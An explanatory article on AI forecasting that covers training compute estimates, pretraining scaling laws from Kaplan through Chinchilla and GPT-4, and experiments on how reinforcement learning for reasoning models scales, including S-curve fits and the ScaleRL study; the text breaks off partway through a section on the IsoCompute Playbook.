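# How long scaling demonstrations take to become scaled systems, and what counts as evidence of scaling

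## Scaling, training compute and the question forecasters ask

In machine learning, scaling means using more computing power to train a model, usually by making the model larger, giving it more data or training it for longer. Much of the progress in language models (systems that learn from text and write text in reply) has come from scaling. Developers usually try a method on a small model first, check whether performance keeps improving as they add computing power, and build the full-size version later, sometimes years later. Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate that delay, because a method that has so far been shown to work only at small scale may still change what the largest models can do.

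Two cases suggest very different delays. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed about five years later, in 2022. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that gap to scaling up. Reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training a language model by rewarding good answers, scaled up much faster. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained with RL to write out long working before it answers. Less than a year later, the company xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart indicating that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the first stage of training and until then by far the larger. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the run as RL "at pretraining scale".

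The contrast is real, but it somewhat overstates how much faster RL scaled. The five years run from the invention of a design to a commercial product, while the shorter span starts when OpenAI already had a curve showing that more RL helped and ends with a training run. Researchers had been rewarding language models for correct answers since 2022, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Counted from then, RL took about three years. A fair comparison needs a unit for the amount of training and names for the stages a method goes through.

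### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks similar, is the speed of a chip.)

For language models the count is easy to approximate. A model has some number of parameters, N, the adjustable values that training sets. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out that passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is 6N per token, so for a training set of D tokens

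training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Companies often keep N and D secret. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives a second method for such cases. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50%. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Some of these estimates are very loose. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4 "speculative", meaning the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

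According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 31-fold error equals about two years of growth, so a forecaster who uses compute estimates alone to date when a method reached full scale could be wrong by that much.

By Epoch AI's count, the original transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 70 million times as much. People in the field measure such gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and this one is nearly eight.

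### Reading a logarithmic axis

Plots of performance against compute almost always use a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. They use one because eight orders of magnitude will not fit on an ordinary axis, and because the relation between compute and performance tends to look simple on a logarithmic one.

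Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an invented example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in which a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If cost is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the three points lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis, they form a curve that flattens sharply, because the first gain of 20 percentage points costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million. The straight line means that the method still works, but also that each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* complains that many people got excited about OpenAI's charts because they overlooked this rise in cost.

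Kaplan and colleagues found a relation of this kind in real models. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. This is a power law, which plots as an exactly straight line only if the vertical axis is logarithmic too. The trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and even small reductions in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do.

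### Two stages of training, and then use

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text and adjusts its parameters according to how wrong it was. The largest dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used held 23 billion tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a late-2025 model in Lambert's survey of recent systems, was pretrained on 25 trillion, about a thousand times as many. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

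In the second stage, RL on checkable tasks, the developer needs questions whose answers a program can verify. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and a final answer, a short program extracts that answer and compares it with 77, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. The developer samples many answers to many questions, adjusts the parameters to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats the process, in some cases hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from a Chinese company, the reward depended only on the final answer, as Epoch AI notes in an essay on such models, but the model still learned to write long chains of reasoning.

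RL yields much less information per operation than pretraining. Pretraining corrects the model on every token of text, whereas a long attempt at a mathematics problem may yield a single 1 or 0. In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimates that the difference in information per FLOP is more than ten-thousandfold. Every attempt also uses compute, including the failed ones. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that R1 generated about two trillion tokens during its RL stage, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. RL also depends on checking attempts quickly. Software can check a proof in a formal language at once, while a robot arm may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher.

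Both stages are training, and the developer does them once. Inference compute is the computing power used each time someone runs the finished model. By the arithmetic above, it is about 2N operations per token, because inference needs no backward pass. Training took 6N operations for each of D tokens, so inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed 3D tokens for users. For the billion-parameter model, that is 60 billion tokens.

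The economic difference between training and inference is larger than the arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which xAI can spread across all its users, whereas inference costs rise with every user and every question. Reasoning models raise inference costs further because they write so much before answering. In one comparison that Ord examines, the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as much text as its base model, although RL had added only roughly 1% to the cost of training. A method that adds little to the cost of training can therefore still be expensive to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that this expense is largely temporary, because the price of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. That seems right for abilities that already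 exist, but falling prices are less help to anyone who wants a new ability as soon as it appears.

### From proof of concept to scaled system

Three terms mark how far a method has got.

- A **proof of concept** is a result showing that a method works at some small scale, whatever it implies about larger ones.
- A **scaling demonstration** is a published result showing that a method keeps improving as its developers spend more compute on it, over a stated range.
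- A **scaled system** is one in which the method uses compute comparable to the largest training runs of its time.

The interval is the time from the scaling demonstration to the scaled system. The 2017 transformer was a proof of concept, as were the 2022 experiments with rewards for correct answers. The o1 announcement, which plotted accuracy rising steadily with RL compute, was a scaling demonstration. The popular five-year figure therefore includes time outside the interval, before anyone had shown how transformers scale.

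Forecasters care about the interval because scaling RL adds little to the cost of training during it and much more afterwards. Ord's cost argument shows why. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses r units, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total from 1 + r to 1 + 10r. The larger r is at the start, the larger the percentage increase in the total.

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
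|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

In the first row, the developer gets ten times as much RL for 9% more compute, which it can get by moving chips from other work. In the third row, the same tenfold increase requires more than five times the compute of a run already among the largest in the world. Amodei described the low-spending end of the table in January 2025, when he wrote that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions.

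Scaling slows as training runs become more expensive. According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers RL alone. Epoch AI expected RL compute to keep growing tenfold every few months until it reached the frontier, perhaps within a year, and then to slow to the growth rate of total training compute. That rate is currently fivefold a year, at which a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

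Budgets and hardware set that slower rate. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising by 49%. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, which accounts for roughly all of the growth in compute. Neither is easy to speed up. A gigawatt-scale data centre, a size the largest sites are now approaching, takes about two years to build. The rate may even fall. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world makes new chips.

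So a forecaster who sees a new method improve steadily at small scale should expect the compute used for it to grow quickly at first, then more slowly. How much that compute improves the models is a separate question. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and Epoch still described the rise as linear in November 2026. If growth in RL compute has slowed since Grok 4, the index does not yet show it. Better algorithms, longer reasoning at inference time and other changes also affect the score, so we cannot use it to determine how much the extra RL contributed.

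Astral Codex Ten argues that scaling the transformer had to wait while companies built up their computing power, but that a new paradigm would not face that delay. If someone invents one in 2030, the essay argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. RL scaled quickly, which fits this argument, but it started from base models that companies had already paid for. A method that had to replace pretraining would not have that advantage.

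## What makes a scaling curve good evidence

Forecasters use scaling curves fitted to completed training runs to predict future ones. Pretraining is the best place to learn when this works, because researchers have fitted such curves for almost a decade and have since trained models large enough to check them. The four most important tests are whether the small runs span several orders of magnitude, whether the researchers retuned the training settings at each size, whether they fixed their formula before the larger run finished, and whether that run's result matched the formula's prediction. Among the best-known pretraining results, only OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 come close to passing all four.

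### The power law for loss

Most researchers now fit the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers can't yet derive E, A, B, α and β from theory, so they estimate them from finished training runs.

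Compute ties N and D together, since training takes about 6ND operations. If a developer always divides the budget between them in the best way, the formula reduces to

L = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β),

C is training compute and k is a constant. On a log-log plot, the reducible part of the loss, L − E, follows a straight line, while L bends and levels off at E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without E. They wrote that the loss must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

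Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that, with Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The essay calls this "poor but predictable scaling", and forecasting depends on the predictability.

### From Hestness to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained leading models from machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on slices of data, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. At each step they searched for the best model size, and in most cases also for the best learning rate and batch size. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. Language models were at the slow end, with each doubling of the data cutting their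 loss by only about 4%.

The power law held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did little better than guessing, and improved along the power law only with more. So a flat result in a very small test may mean only that the test used too little data.

When their language models began to drift above the line on the larger slices of data, Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Retuning was sensible engineering, but it weakens the curve as evidence. If researchers attribute every departure from the line to bad tuning, they can never discover that the line has ended. They can guard against this by writing down their prediction beforehand.

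Kaplan and colleagues applied the same approach to transformers and to compute. Their trends covered six orders of magnitude in model size but only about two in data. Based on their fits, they advised developers to spend most new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

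Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The gap between this rule and Kaplan's widens with scale. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times the data, whereas equal scaling makes both about 32 times larger.

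One cause of the error was the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, which reduces the loss further. A run therefore reaches its best loss only if the schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a short run with a schedule of matching length. The distortion was largest for small budgets, where it made larger, briefly trained models look worse than they were, and it shrank as training approached the full length of the schedule. As a result, the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it really does.

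Kaplan and colleagues had compared schedules and found little difference at convergence, the point where further training stops helping. But they advised stopping well before that point, when the schedule does matter. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that found further causes, including the way Kaplan's team counted parameters and their failure to tune settings separately for each size, choices that distort the results of small models most.

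Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule. Their fits implied that Gopher's compute would best suit a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks in another collection. They acknowledge that they had only two comparable large runs and none at sizes in between. They also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and slightly changed the mix of data, but these changes seem too small to explain so clear a win for a model a quarter of the size.

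Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. A later model that departs from the ratio is therefore not evidence against the scaling law.

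The published error bars deserve less trust than the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. One method gave an exponent of 0.50, with an 80% interval of 0.488 to 0.502. Another gave 0.46, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. These intervals don't overlap, so they can't both contain the true exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, disputes the fit behind the narrower interval.

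Chinchilla corrected how to allocate compute, but Kaplan's broader finding that loss keeps falling as compute grows still held. The gain from the correction was moderate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that switching to Chinchilla's rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, and by less than a factor of ten over much of the range now in use. So a curve can be good evidence that a method scales even when the rule derived from it is not the best way to scale it.

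### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results by extrapolating from smaller models, because it is impractical to try many settings on a model that large. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts.

| What OpenAI predicted | Most compute used by any small run, relative to GPT-4 | When it made the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss on OpenAI's own code | 1/10,000 | Shortly after the run began | Very close |
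| Pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of Python problems | 1/1,000 | Before training ended, using only information from before it began | Close for most groups of problems, too high for the easiest |

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law of compute plus a constant, the same form as above, to models it had trained in the same way as GPT-4. It used no partial results from the GPT-4 run, and it measured the loss on code outside the training set. This is the strongest published evidence for extrapolating loss, because the prediction extended across four orders of magnitude of compute and could easily have failed.

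The coding forecast required more selection. OpenAI measured how often a model's attempts at each problem passed the tests, and found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. This method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a trend can't be estimated from pass rates of zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. As a result, the forecast covered skills that small models already had to some degree, and it gives little guidance about skills that first appear in the large model.

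Outsiders can't check much of this. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's compute or size, and its plots scale compute so that GPT-4's equals 1. It also didn't describe how it tuned the small runs.

Other researchers have had trouble extrapolating even a fraction as far. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. That model is about eight times the size of the largest one they fitted, and would take about sixty times the compute if data grows in proportion. Curves they fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but spread apart further out. The main cause was E, the curve's floor, because the runs contain very little information about it until the curve begins to level off.

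The assumption made about E can decide which of two methods seems better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size. Putting them before each block worked better at every size where the curves were reliable. When the researchers let each design have its own E, the extrapolation favoured putting the layers after each block at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common E for the same runs, it still favoured putting them before each block.

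### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Researchers test abilities with downstream tasks, such as exam questions or reading comprehension, but the scaling curves for these tasks are much less regular than those for loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. Only the sudden jumps fit the popular idea that abilities "emerge" at scale, and forecasters should be equally prepared for the other irregularities.

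Small changes in the experimental set-up also changed the conclusions. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training data, RedPajama and C4, on one question-answering task. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web pages, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and found different trends on three. On one of those three, the trend was missing from one group's results because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, and it appeared when the range was wider.

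The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and one fitting method, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may raise it. More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training FLOP, without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes downstream predictions as noisier than loss predictions, but notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions.

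The most important condition is probably that the training data stays the same. In Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models trained on the same data to the same loss had similar abilities, whichever of the two designs they used. When the data differs, equal loss no longer implies similar abilities. The rule may still have exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in ability. The same paper describes small runs working well for ranking options, which is easier than predicting how good each option will be. With 0.01% of the compute, researchers could predict how 25 training datasets would rank when used to train billion-parameter models.

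Frontier developers change their data from one model to the next, and they add later training stages that raise scores without changing pretraining compute. A loss curve therefore supports only a general expectation that the next model will be better. Forecasting a particular ability requires a curve for that ability. Curves for RL usually plot test scores directly, which avoids having to infer ability from loss but makes the curves subject to the tests' irregularities.

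### How small tests mislead

Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no law. With 16 there was still too much noise for a reliable fit, with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore hurts small models more than large ones, which can make a method seem to improve with scale faster than it does. It also distorts comparisons if researchers tune their own method much more thoroughly than the established one.

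Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a fully open language model, describes variants trained with different peak learning rates. Partway through pretraining, the losses differed, so some learning rates seemed better than others. After the developers lowered the learning rate to zero in each variant, the training losses were equivalent. The apparent gain came from comparing the runs too early, and Kaplan's advice went wrong for much the same reason.

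Comparisons between unfinished training runs can still be useful. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that produce text by repeatedly repairing a corrupted passage. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training improved the loss by a constant 2.45% and left the best settings unchanged, so the researchers could save compute by skipping that step in their small runs. They had to check this first, and readers should look for a similar check when a paper compares unfinished runs.

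Researchers can also forecast the rest of a training run from its early part, with mixed success. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models and statistical methods the first fifth of real training runs and had them predict the remainder. The best forecaster scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of RL, on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

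Small tests can also make a good method look worthless. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefit is small or even negative at low compute and grows as compute rises. His example is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. With made-up numbers, it might save a factor of 1.1 in compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

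The transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, the LSTM, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundred at those of 2023. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as newer normalisation layers and optimisers, each saved less than a factor of two, and the saving did not seem to grow with scale.

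This partly contradicts Hestness and colleagues, who concluded that better designs lower the whole curve without making it steeper. They tested several older designs but no transformers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the earlier conclusion holds for most improvements but not for the transformer, which mattered most.

The larger figures are less certain, however. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Training the largest on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues say that this estimate is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that tuning the LSTM more thoroughly might narrow the gap. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is much more reliable, and it is enough to show that a test at one small size can badly understate a method's value.

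The remedy is to compare a new method with the established one at several sizes and see whether the gap grows. Davidson proposes something similar for companies that want to measure their own progress. They would train this year's algorithms with both last year's compute and this year's, and each time work out how much compute the old algorithms would need to match them. In his invented example, the new algorithms' advantage is about 3 times with this year's compute and 2.5 times with last year's, and the difference is the part that depends on scale. Davidson asks companies to publish this comparison, but none appears to have done so.

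### A checklist for scaling curves

A forecaster can put seven questions to any scaling curve.

1. Range. How many orders of magnitude of compute do the runs cover, and how far beyond them does the forecast reach? Distrust a forecast that reaches much further than the runs themselves, unless similar forecasts have already come true.
2. Tuning. Did the researchers search for good settings at each size, and search as hard for the method they were comparing against?
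3. Completion. Is each point a finished run with a schedule of the right length, or a reading from the middle of a longer one?
4. Formula. Did the researchers fix it, including any floor or ceiling, before they saw the larger result?
5. Larger run. Has anyone trained the larger model, and how close did it come to the prediction? A success here outweighs a good fit to the small runs, because a flexible formula can fit almost any set of past results.
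6. Measure. Does the curve show loss or an ability? If it shows an ability, who chose the tasks, and did the data stay the same?
7. Comparison. Does the advantage over the established method grow, hold steady or shrink as compute rises?

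## Experiments that test whether reinforcement learning scales

At first, nobody outside the companies could investigate such questions about RL, because no curves were public. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, remarked early on that RL had no public scaling laws. The first large study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, appeared in October 2025, about a year after o1. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on a single chip) to compare ways of doing RL. Several other groups published experiments in 2026.

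The results agree that with a fixed model, a fixed set of problems and a stable method, reward rises along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate a short way. But the curve levels off, at a level of reward that depends on the method, the base model and the problems. The largest run in these academic-style studies used roughly a thousandth of the compute that xAI appears to have used for RL on Grok 4.

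### Why reward is harder to fit than loss

Researchers usually track RL by the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so any formula that lets it rise without limit must eventually fail. Pretraining loss has a limit too, but it has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude of compute without reaching that limit. An RL run can climb from near its starting pass rate to near its ceiling within one or two orders of magnitude.

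Useful problems can also run out. In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore dropped a problem permanently once the model solved it in 90% of attempts. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, describes training only on problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%.

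Developers can reuse training problems a limited number of times. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) held the total amount of training constant and varied how often it repeated the same maths problems. Up to 25 repetitions did no visible harm, but with 100 the models overfitted, meaning they learned those particular problems at the expense of new ones.

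The base model also matters, because a problem that one model often solves may be too hard for another. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often a base model already solved them. On easy problems, the model soon settled on a few ways of answering and stopped exploring, unless the training objective included terms that discouraged this. On hard problems, the same terms made training unstable. A curve measured with one base model and one set of problems may therefore be a poor guide to any other combination.

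### An S-curve and a straight line

Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after the developer has spent C units of compute on RL.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. The total gain on offer is A − R0.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain.
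- B sets the steepness. A larger B squeezes the climb into a narrower range of compute.

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.8, with B = 1 and Cmid = 10. At C = 10 it has made half the gain, so its pass rate is 0.2 + 0.6/2 = 0.5. At C = 1 its pass rate is 0.2 + 0.6/11, or about 0.25. A forecaster with only these two points might draw a straight line through them on a logarithmic axis. The line rises by about 0.245 for every tenfold increase in compute.

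| Compute (C) | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.24 |

The line and the S-curve agree at C = 100 because the S-curve is symmetrical around Cmid on a logarithmic axis. Between C = 1 and C = 100 they differ by at most about 0.03, which ordinary noise could hide. At C = 1,000 they differ by 0.2, and by C = 10,000 the line is above 1, which is impossible. Two orders of magnitude of clean data may therefore not be enough to tell whether the next tenfold increase in C will bring a large gain or almost none.

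*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The paper treats RL as changing how often a model picks each of a fixed set of strategies. Under strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem, it proves that the S-curve and the straight line both approximate the model's progress well over a limited stretch.

They also tried both formulas on real runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted each formula to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. In the maths-only run, later scores stayed closer to the straight line than to the S-curve. In the run that combined maths and coding, scores levelled off as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin.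 Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, and the only difference in their problem sets was that the second added about 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in maths.

### What ScaleRL predicted

Most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems, of which they kept 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, because reward rises quickly before settling into the S-shape.

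The researchers combined the best choices from their comparisons into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. Fitting the whole run moved the ceiling only to 0.655, within the 0.02 margin they had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, and a curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours matched its results up to 45,000.

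This is good evidence that the curve is regular, but the forecasts don't extend far. The fit to the 100,000-hour run gave B = 1.7, which means that going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only about 13 times as much compute. Late in the run, each doubling of compute adds about two-thirds of the remaining gain. Predicting the second half of such a run is therefore a fairly easy test, because little gain remains.

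The choice of formula still made a large difference. A power law fitted to the same stretch, from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, put the ceiling at 1.0, which meant the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645. The comparison is slightly biased toward the S-curve, because Khatri and colleagues searched only for S-curve ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. But their best fit fell well inside that range, so the limits probably didn't produce it.

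### Ceiling and speed

For forecasters, the most useful part of the study is its distinction between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that only help a run approach it sooner. Either kind helps a developer with a fixed budget, but only the ceiling matters much when compute grows by several orders of magnitude.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
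| Replacing DAPO, a common rule for turning rewards into updates, with the newer CISPO or GSPO | Raised the ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending updated parameters at once to the chips that write answers | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
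| Different ways of averaging and rescaling rewards | Mostly speed |

Higher precision helps because it reduces rounding differences between two sets of chips. One set generates the answers and the other calculates the updates, using different software. Small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token, and the training algorithm treats the discrepancy as real. Without the higher precision, a forecaster would have seen the curve flatten near 0.52 and might have concluded that RL had reached its limit on these problems.

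Components don't divide neatly into those that raise the ceiling and those that increase speed, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the complete ScaleRL recipe, most variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, hardly lowered the ceiling but reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. A component that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may do little for the ceiling of a good one, perhaps because several components fix the same instability.

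Two of the changes in the table would look bad in a short test, because small batches and short answers lead early and fall behind later. A developer who tuned RL on a small budget would therefore choose them and reach a lower ceiling. Small batches also made performance on outside tests stagnate early, even while the pass rate on the researchers' own test problems kept improving.

The evidence also has a selection effect, because the S-curve predicted the later performance of stable recipes, but many recipes don't stay stable. The baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit. A smooth early curve doesn't rule out this kind of failure, and researchers often have to run a recipe for longer to learn whether it is stable.

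### How the problems and the base model set the limit

*IsoCompute Playbook* asks how to spend a given RL budget. Its experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours and used three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured compute by the total number of answers the model writes:

total answers = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates.

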